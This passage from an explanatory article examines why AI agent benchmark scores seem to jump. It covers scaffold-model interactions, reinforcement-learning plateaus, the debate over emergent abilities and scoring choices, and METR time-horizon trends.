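These gains are small compared with those from a larger search budget, but the single agents already had large budgets and context management. For Mythos 5, the 5.3-point gain eliminated almost half of the remaining failures. The single agents and the multi-agent systems didn't have equal budgets, so we can't tell from the scores whether dividing the work helped or the gains came only from the extra computing.

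### Crossing models with scaffolds

To find out whether a jump came from the model or the scaffold, a developer would have to test both the old and new models with both the old and new scaffolds. By OpenRouter's figures, a product that switched from GPT-5.6 Sol with one search turn to Opus 5 with 25 turns would improve from 46.3% to 89.0%. Without the other two scores, the developer couldn't tell how much of that 42.7-point gain came from each change.

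Changing the model first would have lowered the score by 10.5 points, and the larger budget would then have added 53.2. Raising the budget first would have added 36.1 points, and the new model another 6.6. The new model's contribution has no single value because it does worse than the old one with a small budget and better with a large one, which statisticians call an interaction. *MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of models and scaffolds on medical tasks, sets out the general version of the method, which divides the variation in scores among the model, the scaffold, their interaction and the differences between repeated runs.

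In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with each of three scaffolds on the first two levels of GAIA, and published the hypotheses before collecting the data. The first scaffold was a simple loop of reasoning and acting, the second wrote a plan and then carried it out, and the third had separate roles for planning, acting and reviewing. On the second level, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 56% with the simple loop and 84% with the separate roles. For GPT-5.5, the gap between the best and worst scaffold was only six points.

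The 28-point gap for Opus 4.7 excludes attempts that failed because of a fault in how Anthropic's service and its software worked together. Counting those attempts as wrong answers reduces the gap to 14 points. The scaffolds also had different tools, as the simple loop had a web browser instead of the search tool that the other two had. Those two improved Opus's odds of success by similar amounts, but both also planned ahead, so we can't tell from the study whether the search tool or the planning made the difference.

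*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) found a much smaller effect in programming. It tested three open models with each of three scaffolds on 642 tasks. The model accounted for 2.7% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, and the scaffold for 0.3%. Both shares are small because most of the variation in single pass-or-fail results comes from the tasks and from chance. If the agents solved about half of the tasks, these shares correspond to standard deviations in success rate of about eight percentage points between models and three between scaffolds. The scaffold had more effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one scaffold and 2.6 million with another.

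Those three scaffolds were all designed for coding. Differences can be far larger when one scaffold suits the task and the other doesn't. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites results from HAL, a public leaderboard for agents, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% with a coding scaffold and 34% with a general-purpose one, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%. How much of a jump comes from the scaffold therefore depends heavily on how poorly the old scaffold suited the task.

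Some evidence suggests that better models depend less on their scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected published coding scores in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. However, different teams produced these scores, and a model that already solves three-quarters of the tasks has less room to vary. Starace saw the same trend on GAIA's easier level, where the gap between scaffolds shrank from 25 points for Anthropic's smallest model to three for its largest. On the harder level, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so they didn't shrink. Scaffolds may therefore stop mattering for tasks that are easy for a model but still matter for the harder tasks people move on to.

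An older model with a good scaffold can also beat a newer one with a bad scaffold. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and two newer Claude models with each of four scaffolds on customer-service tasks. GPT-4o solved 67% with its best scaffold, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 53% with its worst and 73% with its best. Each combination ran on only 15 tasks, so the gap between 53% and 67% is two tasks.

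For web research, Anthropic comes closest to the necessary test. It ran Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp with the same kind of scaffold, and Opus 4.6 scored 20 points higher at equal average token use, so the change of model mattered a great deal in this case. But apart from the model, Anthropic varied only the token budget, and none of these studies tests each of two releases of a web research agent with both releases' scaffolds.

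Even that test could be hard to interpret, because developers sometimes train a model inside a particular scaffold. For this reason, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) tested models in a minimal scaffold written for the study, which none of them could have been trained in. If a company trains its new model inside its new scaffold, the old model may gain little from that scaffold, and the new model may lose much of its advantage without it. The interaction would then be large, and neither the training nor the scaffold alone would have produced the jump.

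## Does an agent learn in jumps during training?

An agent's score can also jump while the scaffold stays fixed, if the model learns abruptly. When reinforcement learning rewards only final success, the success rate can stay near zero for hundreds of updates to the model's weights and then climb quickly.

### Why rare successes make training slow

The group-relative advantage only compares attempts within a group, so the model learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail or all succeed. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, a group of 16 attempts contains at least one success with probability 1 − (1 − p)^16. This is about 1.6% when the success rate is 0.1%, and about 56% when it is 5%.

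The table shows how many groups contain both successes and failures when each update uses 48 questions with 16 attempts each.

| Success rate | Share of groups with mixed results | Mixed groups per update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.16% | 0.08 |
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 0.8 |
| 1% | 15% | 7 |
| 5% | 56% | 27 |
| 50% | almost 100% | 48 |
| 95% | 56% | 27 |
| 99% | 15% | 7 |

Each success the model learns from makes further successes more likely, so mixed groups become more common and learning speeds up. Suppose each update raises the logarithm of the odds of success in proportion to the share of mixed groups. Raising the success rate from 0.1% to 1% then takes about four and a half times as many updates as raising it from 1% to 95%. A graph of the success rate would show a long flat stretch followed by a steep climb, even though the rule stays the same throughout.

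This calculation assumes that all questions are equally hard. If a model always solves 5% of the questions and never solves the rest, its average is also 5%, but it has no mixed groups and learns nothing. Real training falls somewhere in between. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a run with 64,000 questions and eight attempts at a time per question. For many hard questions, the model went through long stretches of training without a single correct attempt, especially when it was weak. The paper's remedy is to add hints to such questions during training so that some attempts succeed.

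Uninformative groups also weaken the updates that do happen. *Selective Rollout* (2026) found that, in training on text-based household tasks, about 40% of the attempts in a typical update had an advantage of zero. The update averages over all attempts, so these attempts shrank it by about 40%. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports that models performed worse at points in training when more questions had only failed attempts (correlation −0.86). This is weak evidence that those questions caused the worse performance, since a worse model will also fail every attempt on more questions.

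### How gaps in difficulty create plateaus

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, proved when such plateaus appear in a simplified version of multi-step work. A small neural network gets a starting state and a list of operations, which it must apply in the right order. It earns a reward only if the final state is correct. The network can already apply any single operation almost perfectly, so it only has to learn which one comes next, and it starts training with no preference among them.

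The proof assumes that a wrong sequence of operations almost never leads to the right final state. It applies as the number of possible states becomes very large. Training mixes tasks of several lengths in equal shares, and each length is a fixed multiple of the one before.

In this setting, the learning signal from L-step tasks is proportional to p^L × (1 − p), where p is roughly the step accuracy. At a step accuracy of 80%, a five-step task gives a signal about 23,000 times as strong as a 50-step task. At 98%, it is only two and a half times as strong. Short tasks therefore provide almost all of the learning signal at first, and long tasks contribute only once the model is accurate enough to finish some of them.

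The theorem concerns the wait between reaching 99% success at one task length and reaching 1% at the next. If the gaps between lengths are very large, this wait is long, and success then rises quickly from 1% to 99%. Moderate gaps make the wait much shorter. For example, when the shortest tasks have five steps, the wait grows with about the fourth power of the number of states if the gaps are very large, but with at most about the 0.9th power if each length is three times the one before.

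The difference depends on whether the model learns from both task lengths at the same time. With moderate gaps in length, the model starts to succeed at the longer tasks while it is still learning from the shorter ones. With large gaps, it learns almost all it can from the short tasks before it gets anything from the long ones. It still improves slowly during the plateau, but its success rate on the long tasks doesn't show this. Compounding errors hide the early progress here, so they are not an entirely separate explanation from abrupt learning.

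Huang and colleagues also proved that supervised fine-tuning avoids the initial flat stretch, because it corrects the model at every step. This is a theoretical reason for the usual practice of fine-tuning an agent before reinforcement learning.

They then tested the idea on multiplication. Qwen2.5-1.5B passed 90% accuracy within 100 updates when trained only on three-digit or four-digit numbers, but stayed at zero for all 1,000 updates when trained only on five-digit numbers. With a mixture of every length from three to nine digits, the model learned the lengths roughly in order, each soon after the one before. With only three, six and nine digits, progress stalled for long periods, and the model still hadn't made the jump to nine-digit numbers when training stopped.

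These tasks differ only in length. A hard research question may also require rare knowledge, a different kind of source or a new plan, and Huang and colleagues note that their theory doesn't cover planning or search. Adding easier research questions should help when they give the agent practice in the skills that the harder ones require, but we can't tell from the theorem how often that happens.

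### Plateaus and sudden rises in coding tasks

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) produced the full pattern with language models in *RL Grokking Recipe*. Researchers use "grokking" to mean sudden success after a long delay. The team's main task came from Manufactoria, a 2010 browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. The team invented a text language for the factories, so no model could have seen solutions in it. In one family of puzzles, called HAS, the factory must accept only tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours.

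Before training, Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of these puzzles, even with 128 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only complete solutions made no progress, as the calculation above predicts. The researchers then gave partial credit for the share of test cases a factory passed. This reward rose for about 100 updates and then levelled off, while complete solutions remained extremely rare.

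But the partial credit had made complete solutions just common enough to learn from. When the researchers switched back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 updates and then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

The researchers saw similar curves with another model and on other tasks. Nemotron-14B, a larger model from a different family, also had a plateau and a sudden rise on HAS. Qwen3-4B-Instruct did the same when it learned to write programs that simulate bouncing balls. Its success rate jumped to about 70% after roughly 200 updates, and it needed no partial credit because the untrained model could already solve a few of the problems. In a run on another family of Manufactoria puzzles, REGEX, success rose in the same way but later collapsed when the researchers kept training.

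Partial credit didn't always help. On a harder family of puzzles, the partial-credit score rose a little and levelled off, and the model never found a complete solution. Practice on easier puzzles didn't always help either. After training on basic puzzles, the model practised on one of two families of similar difficulty before moving to HAS. It mastered HAS almost completely after practising on REGEX puzzles, which also involve colour patterns, but its success rate stayed low after practising on puzzles that treat the colours as binary numbers. A smooth range of difficulty is therefore not enough if the easier tasks teach the wrong skill.

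The new skills were also narrow. After the jump, the bouncing-ball model solved 60–70% of the problems in some new combinations of the situations it had practised. It solved less than 10% of the hard versions of the practised situations and almost none of the problems with qualitatively different trajectories.

### New ability or more dependable ability?

Researchers disagree about how reinforcement learning raises a model's success rate. It might teach the model to do something it couldn't do before, or make it do reliably what it previously did only occasionally. In the second case, the model should also be able to solve the problem before reinforcement learning if it gets enough attempts.

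In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning on problems in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt at each, but the base models caught up and then overtook them when given tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about nine points ahead at 128 attempts. During one training run, the share of training problems solved on the first attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

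Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this result. Yue and colleagues read the untrained model's reasoning on 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems it had solved, and found at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of them. On a harder competition test, the untrained model could solve almost every problem that the trained model solved. They conclude that this kind of training mostly makes existing ability more dependable. They found that distillation, in which a model learns from a stronger model's reasoning, can add new ability. They left open whether training agents over many turns would give a different result.

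Becoming more reliable can still be a large improvement. A model that goes from solving a question on 5% of its attempts to solving it on 80% has learned nothing new by this standard, because even at 5% it would almost certainly solve the question at least once in 128 attempts.

The Manufactoria result is the strongest evidence on the other side. If the untrained model failed all 128 attempts on each of the 100 test puzzles, it failed 12,800 times. Its average success rate could still have been as high as about 0.02%, so the experiment can't prove that the ability was absent. But a rate that low would have been useless to any user, and after training the model solved all of the puzzles.

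Part of the disagreement disappears when we consider single steps and whole tasks separately. An agent that chooses the right action half the time will complete a 20-step task without error about once in a million attempts. At 90% per step, it will complete the task 12% of the time. In a test with 128 attempts per task, the agent would almost certainly fail every attempt at the lower rate and succeed in about 15 at the higher one. This would look like a new ability, even though the agent hasn't learned any new actions.

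*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) reports something close to this in agents that write code, call tools, query databases and cross a simulated frozen lake. Unlike the models in Yue and colleagues' experiments, the trained agents solved more tasks than the untrained ones even when both got many attempts. The trained agent's individual actions were fairly plausible under the untrained model, but the untrained model was far less likely to produce the whole sequence.

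However, the trained agents weren't generally better at single steps. When Zhu and colleagues put the trained and untrained versions of Qwen3-4B in the same situations, the trained one chose better actions in only 46.8% of the coding situations and 42.8% of those on the lake. But when the researchers inserted a wrong action, the trained version chose the better next action in about two-thirds of cases. It then completed 38.5% of the coding tasks, compared with 22.9% for the untrained version.

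Training had raised the agent's repair rate but not its step accuracy. On the coding task, the quality of single actions even fell slightly during training, while success on whole tasks rose. A developer who tested only single steps would have missed the improvement.

Repairs take time, so the trained agents' advantage shrank when they were allowed only a few turns, and on some tasks it disappeared or reversed. A tight step limit in a product could therefore hide much of the improvement from training, and users would get all of it at once if the developer later raised the limit.

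The evidence for web search is thinner. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 200 questions and tested it on 100 new ones that required two searches, with the agent needing the first result to write the second query. With 64 attempts per question, the trained agent solved 81 questions and the untrained one 77. With one attempt, the trained agent was slightly worse, at 33.5% compared with 36.3%.

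Zhai and colleagues interpret this as an expansion of what the agent can do, but the difference is small. The trained agent solved five questions that the untrained agent never solved, and failed one question that the untrained agent could solve. If training had made no difference, a split at least this uneven among six questions would still occur about 22% of the time. The agent also searched only ten paragraphs per question, which is very different from searching the web. The researchers think training made the model use its more successful existing strategies more often, which doesn't require it to learn a new one.

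Li and colleagues' comparison of one attempt with three, described earlier, mostly suggests that their agent became more reliable at tasks it could already do, but three attempts are too few to tell whether it had learned anything new.

How well developers can predict a jump depends on which account is right. If training mainly makes existing ability dependable, they can get an early warning by running the current model many times on each question. A model that solves 30% of questions on the first attempt but 80% within 100 attempts has a lot of room to improve quickly. If training creates new ability, the same test may show nothing before the success rate rises. In the Manufactoria experiment, 128 attempts gave no sign of the coming jump, although the partial-credit score showed some progress.

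### Ability that a little training brings out

A small amount of training can also have a large effect when a model already has most of the necessary skills but rarely uses them together. Researchers call this latent ability. It came up before agents became common, in the debate over abilities that seem to appear only once models reach a certain size. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (2024) found that fine-tuning models on a task lowers the size at which they can do it. The researchers could use results from small fine-tuned models to predict when an ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much compute.

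They couldn't say why this worked. Fine-tuning might speed up a change that further pre-training would have caused anyway, or it might bring out an ability the model already had. Either way, an ability that seems absent in ordinary use may need only a little training to appear.

*LIMI* (2025) applied a similar idea to agents by training a model on only 78 carefully chosen examples of programming and research work. The model scored 73.5% on AgencyBench, a test of agent tasks, well ahead of models trained on up to 128 times as many examples. The paper concludes that the quality of examples matters more than their quantity. But 78 examples can hardly teach a model to program from scratch, so it must have learned most of the necessary skills earlier. Differences between the underlying models could also explain part of its lead.

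*Learning to Act with Task Progress* (2026) trained small agents to imitate a stronger one, which completed 88.1% of unfamiliar tasks. The small agents completed 72.4% after 404 demonstrations and 76.9% after 808. Doubling the demonstrations added only 4.5 points, so most of what the small agents could learn this way came from the first 404.

Demonstrations can also narrow what a model does. Zhai and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of their search model on 200 expert trajectories for the same questions they had used in reinforcement learning. With 64 attempts, this copy solved 73 of the 100 two-search questions, four fewer than the untrained model. It also tried only about 15 different search sequences per question instead of 40. A few demonstrations may bring out one good way of working and suppress others that the model would sometimes need.

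### What users of released agents can see

Abrupt learning probably explains less of the progress in released web research agents than the coding experiments might suggest. Those experiments deliberately used tasks that the model almost never solved, whereas research agents usually succeed fairly often by the time reinforcement learning begins, as Li and colleagues' agent did after fine-tuning. The success rate on individual questions can still be stuck at zero even when the average is higher.

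Averages also smooth out separate jumps. Suppose an agent's overall score depends equally on 50 skills, and each skill goes from useless to reliable at a different time. Each jump adds only two points, so the overall score climbs fairly evenly. Sun and colleagues similarly note that when problems of mixed difficulty are scored together, the easier ones can hide sudden progress on the hardest. For the overall score to jump, many skills would have to improve together, or the agent would have to acquire one that almost every long task needs, such as recovering from a wrong turn. The results from Zhu and colleagues make recovery a plausible candidate, but their training curve shows success on whole tasks rising without a clear break.

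Users can't tell whether a model improved evenly or suddenly during training, because they only see finished versions. In Sun and colleagues' setup, 1,000 updates took about three days on 16 graphics processors, so the plateau of 450 updates lasted less than a day and a half. Companies release new versions weeks or months apart, so users would see the same two scores in either case.

Developers also choose which version to release. They can discard the versions from the plateau and stop training before a collapse like the one on the REGEX puzzles, so the public sees only the best-performing version. To find out whether a released agent learned abruptly, someone would need to test versions saved throughout its training, with separate scores for skills such as searching, checking and recovering from mistakes. The companies behind the most widely used agents have those versions but rarely publish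 such results.

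## Can the choice of score make smooth progress look sudden?

In Sun and colleagues' experiment with factory puzzles, the model's partial-credit score rose while it still solved almost no complete puzzles, so a chart of complete solutions would have hidden its progress. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about how many reported jumps come from the choice of score. The dispute began over language models that answer in a single reply, but it matters for agents too, because most agent tests give credit only for complete success.

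### Abilities that seemed to come from nowhere

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of tasks on which small models did no better than chance and large ones did much better. It defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. On a set of short arithmetic problems, for example, GPT-3 models scored close to zero over several orders of magnitude of training compute, until scores rose sharply at 13 billion parameters. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), cites an even steeper case, in which accuracy on three-digit addition was 1% at 6 billion parameters, 8% at 13 billion and 80% at 175 billion.

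A flat score had already misled people about what larger models would do. GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suspected that the architecture or training objective was the problem and suggested a different design. Google's PaLM later beat chance without that redesign when it was scaled up to 540 billion parameters.

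Wei and colleagues recognized that scoring might be partly responsible for the jumps. If a long answer earns credit only when every character is right, small improvements can accumulate without raising the score. On six of the tasks, they also measured the probability the models gave to the correct answer, and this improved even among small models whose accuracy was flat. But they considered scoring an incomplete explanation, because some jumps occurred on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice.

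### How steady progress becomes a steep curve

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the choice of score explains most of the reported jumps. Suppose a model has to write a five-digit sum and gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others. The probability that the whole number is right is p^5, which compounds in the same way as success across an agent's steps. An alternative score, token edit distance, counts the token changes, additions and deletions needed to correct the answer. If each digit is one token, the average distance is about 5 × (1 − p), so it falls in a straight line as p rises.

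| Accuracy per digit | Average number of wrong digits | Whole number correct |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.03% |
| 40% | 3 | 1% |
| 60% | 2 | 8% |
| 80% | 1 | 33% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

Each row has one fewer wrong digit than the row above. The share of correct numbers rises by one percentage point with the first improvement and by 67 with the last.

A small test or a wide gap between model sizes can also make the curve look more abrupt. A model that is right 0.03% of the time will almost certainly score zero on a 100-question test, which hides the early progress. Of the four GPT-3 models that outsiders could query, the largest had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so any steep rise between those two sizes would look like a single leap.

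Schaeffer and colleagues tested this account on two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The GPT-3 models' scores jumped when only exact answers counted, but improved smoothly when the researchers scored the same answers by edit distance. With more test questions, even the small models did better than chance.

They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks and the source of many claims of emergence. More than 92% of the emergent abilities that earlier researchers had identified there appeared under either exact match or the usual multiple-choice score, which gives credit only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. That probability can rise slowly without improving the score until it overtakes the others. This partly answers Wei and colleagues' point about classification tasks. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored some of these tasks with the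 Brier score, which measures how far the model's probabilities are from the correct answer, the jumps disappeared.

### Is the smoother score a better one?

Berti and colleagues object that edit distance is a poor measure of arithmetic. The sum of 4237 and 5487 is 9724, and a model that answers 2724 has only one digit wrong but is off by 7,000. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) raises a similar problem with a word-unscrambling task, where edit distance hardly distinguished easy questions from hard ones and was only weakly related to how many words the models got exactly right. A smooth curve is less informative if its score has little to do with the ability in question.

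Berti and colleagues also point out that accuracy on the larger arithmetic tests still rose from under 10% to almost 100% between neighbouring models. Schaeffer and colleagues plotted these results on a logarithmic axis, which makes such a rise look gentle. The criticism of the chart is fair, but the p^5 formula also predicts a steep rise, so steepness alone doesn't refute Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation.

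Jumps that remain under scores that give partial credit are harder to explain by the choice of score. Berti and colleagues list four such cases from Wei and colleagues' paper, including French-to-English translation and questions about the periodic table.

### Jumps that survive a continuous score

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained more than 30 models on the same collection of text. They compared the models by pre-training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On eight of twelve tests, scores improved from the beginning as the loss fell. The other four tests were exams in English and Chinese and school mathematics problems in both languages. On these, scores for models of every size stayed at chance level until the loss fell to about 2.2, then started to improve.

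Du and colleagues then rescored the two exams with continuous measures, the probability that the model gave to the right option and the Brier score. Both still showed the threshold. The Brier score also improved somewhat before the threshold, but it can improve without the model knowing more. With four options, a model that puts all its confidence in a random guess averages 1.5 on their version of the score, where zero is perfect. A model that knows just as little but gives each option 25% gets 0.75.

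Once the loss fell below 2.2, accuracy climbed gradually. The models' curves therefore have a real bend that remains with a continuous score, but Du and colleagues' results don't show an ability appearing all at once.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) offer a third explanation in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. At each model size, they trained hundreds of small models that differed only in their random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The models practised adding numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the results fell into two clusters, one for models that mostly failed and one for models that did well.

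As the models got larger, the share of successful training runs grew gradually, but the most common result switched abruptly from failure to success. Developers usually train only one model at each size, so they might see a jump that would have appeared at a different size with another random seed. If the chance of a successful run rises from 20% to 50% to 80% over three sizes, one developer may first succeed at the third size and another at the second.

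The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous score based on the worst-predicted token in each answer, so the scoring hadn't created them. One abrupt change also remained. No model with fewer than three layers learned the longer sums, whatever its seed, but some three-layer models did, even though most runs succeeded only at much larger sizes.

Training a large model hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers took the small language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, reset its last layers to random values and trained it further, 80 times for each mixture of news text and exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, most models scored near zero. At 10% the scores formed two clusters, and above 20% every model scored at least about as well as guessing. The two clusters at 10% were also clear in the continuous loss (p < 0.001).

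This is weaker evidence about large models than the addition results are about small ones. The models in the lower cluster scored near zero, when guessing would have given 25%, because they didn't answer in the required format. So the seeds differed mainly in whether the model learned how to answer a multiple-choice question. Resetting the last layers also leaves most of the earlier training in place.

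### What the reviews of 2026 conclude

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of score explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. It cites sharp changes in continuous scores, the loss on individual examples and models' internal representations. It also cites a study in which abilities mostly appeared at similar stages regardless of the seed, though a few runs differed substantially. Nobody yet knows how often large models split into clusters like those in the addition experiment.

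Berti and colleagues, whose survey now covers work from 2026, also conclude that some sharp changes are real. But they report a study of the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, that found no sharp transition on any test. The study covered 1,186 models on six tests and 4,569 on six harder ones. Its result doesn't rule out jumps within single model families, because a curve fitted to thousands of different models will smooth out jumps that occur at different model sizes.

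The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* treats the suddenness as contested. Some researchers think benchmark curves can't settle the question. Berti and colleagues favour this view and want evidence of a new internal mechanism before they call an ability emergent. The philosopher Vladimír Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, likewise argues that the debate over scores misses what emergence is. But the benchmark curve may be what matters to someone deciding whether an agent has become useful.

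### Four ways to score the same agent

Developers commonly score agents in four ways. Partial credit counts each part of a task that the agent gets right, while single-run success counts only tasks that end correctly. Developers can also run the agent k times on each task and count the task as solved if at least one run succeeds, or only if all k runs do. If each run succeeds independently with probability q, these last two scores are 1 − (1 − q)^k and q^k.

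The table shows all four scores for an agent whose tasks each have five conditions, which it meets independently and with equal probability.

| Conditions met | Single-run success | At least one of eight runs | All eight runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63% | 10% | 57% | almost 0% |
| 79% | 30% | 94% | almost 0% |
| 87% | 50% | 99.6% | 0.4% |
| 93% | 70% | almost 100% | 6% |
| 98% | 90% | almost 100% | 43% |

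Raising single-run success from 70% to 90% increases the chance that all eight runs succeed from about 6% to 43%, but it adds five points to the partial-credit score and almost nothing to the chance that at least one run succeeds. Raising single-run success from 10% to 30% adds 37 points to the chance of at least one success and leaves the chance that all eight succeed near zero. Two people who track the same agent with different scores could therefore disagree about which version made the big jump.

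These figures hold only if every task is equally hard for the agent, which is rarely true. Suppose an agent always succeeds on half of its tasks and succeeds 40% of the time on the rest. Its average is 70%, but it succeeds in all eight runs on 50% of the tasks, compared with 6% if the tasks were equally hard. If it improves to 80% on the harder half, its average rises to 90%, but its score for all eight runs rises only to 58%. That is a gain of eight points, whereas the same rise in the average would add 37 points if the tasks were equally hard. Since the average doesn't show how consistent an agent is, a developer has to repeat the runs and count the results for each task.

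### When does a nonlinear score make a jump unreal?

A jump in an all-or-nothing score can reflect a real jump in what users get. A bank transfer fails if one digit of the account number is wrong. For a person who needs the whole task done, an agent that goes from finishing 8% of tasks to 33% has become about four times as productive. Partial credit would understate the improvement because it counts work this person can't use.

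The same test applies to repeated runs. Imagine an agent that updates a shop's prices every day. If nobody checks the updates and a single wrong one would ruin the accounts, the owner should care about the chance that every update is right. Over eight days, that chance rises from 6% to 43% when the success rate for each update goes from 70% to 90%. If an employee can correct each bad update for the same small cost, the expected number of errors matters more, and it falls from 2.4 to 0.8, in direct proportion to the failure rate. If the owner can easily recognise a good update, they could instead run the agent eight times and keep one that worked, and even a 30% success rate would have served them well.

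The objection does hold when the claim is about a change inside the model. If someone says an agent suddenly learned to plan, a jump in completed tasks is poor evidence, because a small, steady gain in step accuracy could have produced it. It would be better evidence if a continuous score also jumped.

Even so, a smooth overall score doesn't prove that the model changed gradually. Barez and colleagues describe induction heads, parts of a network that continue a pattern by looking up what followed it earlier in the text. They form during a short stretch of training, and a score designed for this skill changes abruptly as they do. The score compares how well the model predicts the 500th token of a text with how well it predicts the 50th. The model's overall loss shows only a small bump, because it averages over everything the model is learning.

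In some controlled experiments, many such heads developed gradually, but their combined effect on the model's behaviour appeared suddenly. So a sudden change in one well-chosen skill doesn't mean that any single component changed suddenly.

Even when underlying progress is smooth, the useful score can also be hard to predict. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* reports that, on the word task, even a precise forecast of a continuous score would give too noisy an estimate of exact-match accuracy to be useful. Agents pose the same problem. If a developer expects 98% step accuracy, plus or minus half a percentage point, the compounding formula gives a success rate of 28% to 47% on a 50-step task. A result of 47% would surprise people who expected 28%, even though the forecast of step accuracy was good.

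### Checking a reported jump

Suppose three successive versions of a research agent score 35%, 35% and 55% on a test of 100 questions. The agent seems to have made no progress at first and then improved suddenly in the last version.

These scores are too uncertain to establish a sudden jump. The 95% confidence interval for the final gain of 20 points runs from about 6 to 34, if we treat the tests as independent samples. The agent very probably improved, but its true success rates could easily have been 30%, 40% and 50%, which is steady progress. With 1,266 questions, the number in BrowseComp, the interval would run from about 16 to 24 points, and a steady rise would no longer fit the scores. A score of zero on a small test is also uncertain, because an agent that fails all of 100 questions could still have a success rate of up to 3%.

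Scores on separate groups of questions may change differently from the total score. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* attributes some apparent jumps to easy and hard questions whose scores move in opposite directions for a while and cancel out. In the invented example, the agent's score might go from 60% to 50% to 70% on the easier half of the questions, and from 10% to 20% to 40% on the harder half. The average would stay at 35% and then jump to 55%, even though the agent improved on the harder questions at both steps. But each half has only 50 questions, so changes of ten points could be chance, and splitting up a test works better when the test is large.

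A continuous score can show whether progress was hidden before the jump. The developer can regrade the old runs by, say, the share of conditions that the agent confirmed with evidence. If that share rose evenly over the three versions, all-or-nothing grading probably produced much of the jump. If it stayed flat and then leapt, the grading didn't cause the jump. The score has to reward real progress, because a careless version would also favor an agent that mentions more of the conditions without checking them.

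*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhilin Zhao, 2026), a monograph on the theory of deep learning, also recommends varying the prompts and removing any worked examples from them. If the jump disappears when the developer rewords the instructions, the new version may only have become better at following the original wording.

To rule out luck in training, the developer would have to train each version with several seeds. If two of five training runs of the new version scored 35% and the other three scored 68%, the average would again be about 55%, but no run would have scored near it.

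## Do the measured records show jumps or a fast trend?

The gap between a new result and the earlier trend is easiest to judge when measured in months of progress at the earlier rate. An agent is three months ahead if it scores today what the trend would reach three months from now.

Many AI records grow roughly exponentially, so the trend has a doubling time. If the doubling time is D days, a new result is D × log₂(measured/predicted) days ahead of the trend, or behind it if the number is negative.

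### Late 2025 on METR's tasks

Many users felt that coding agents improved suddenly around the end of 2025. This can be checked against METR's time horizons, which measure how long a task takes a skilled human when an agent has a 50% success rate on it. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports a horizon of 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released 109 days later.

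METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, a horizon of 214 minutes should have grown to about 381 minutes after 109 days (214 × 2^(109/131)). Opus 4.5 was about a month behind that trend.

This test is slightly unfair because METR included Opus 4.5 when it estimated the doubling time. But estimating it from GPT-4 and GPT-5 alone gives about 148 days, which predicts 357 minutes, still more than Opus 4.5 reached. The choice of trend and starting point matters more, as the table shows.

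| Starting point | Doubling time | Prediction for Opus 4.5 | Measured result (320 minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 89 days (trend since 2024) | 500 minutes | 2 months behind |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 131 days (trend since 2023) | 381 minutes | 1 month behind |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 196 days (trend since 2019) | 315 minutes | On trend |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, February 2025 | 131 days | 254 minutes | 6 weeks ahead |
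| GPT-4, March 2023 | 196 days | 114 minutes | 9 to 10 months ahead |

The large lead in the last row built up over more than two years. GPT-5 was already far ahead of the same slow trend in August, so the lead isn't evidence of a break in November.

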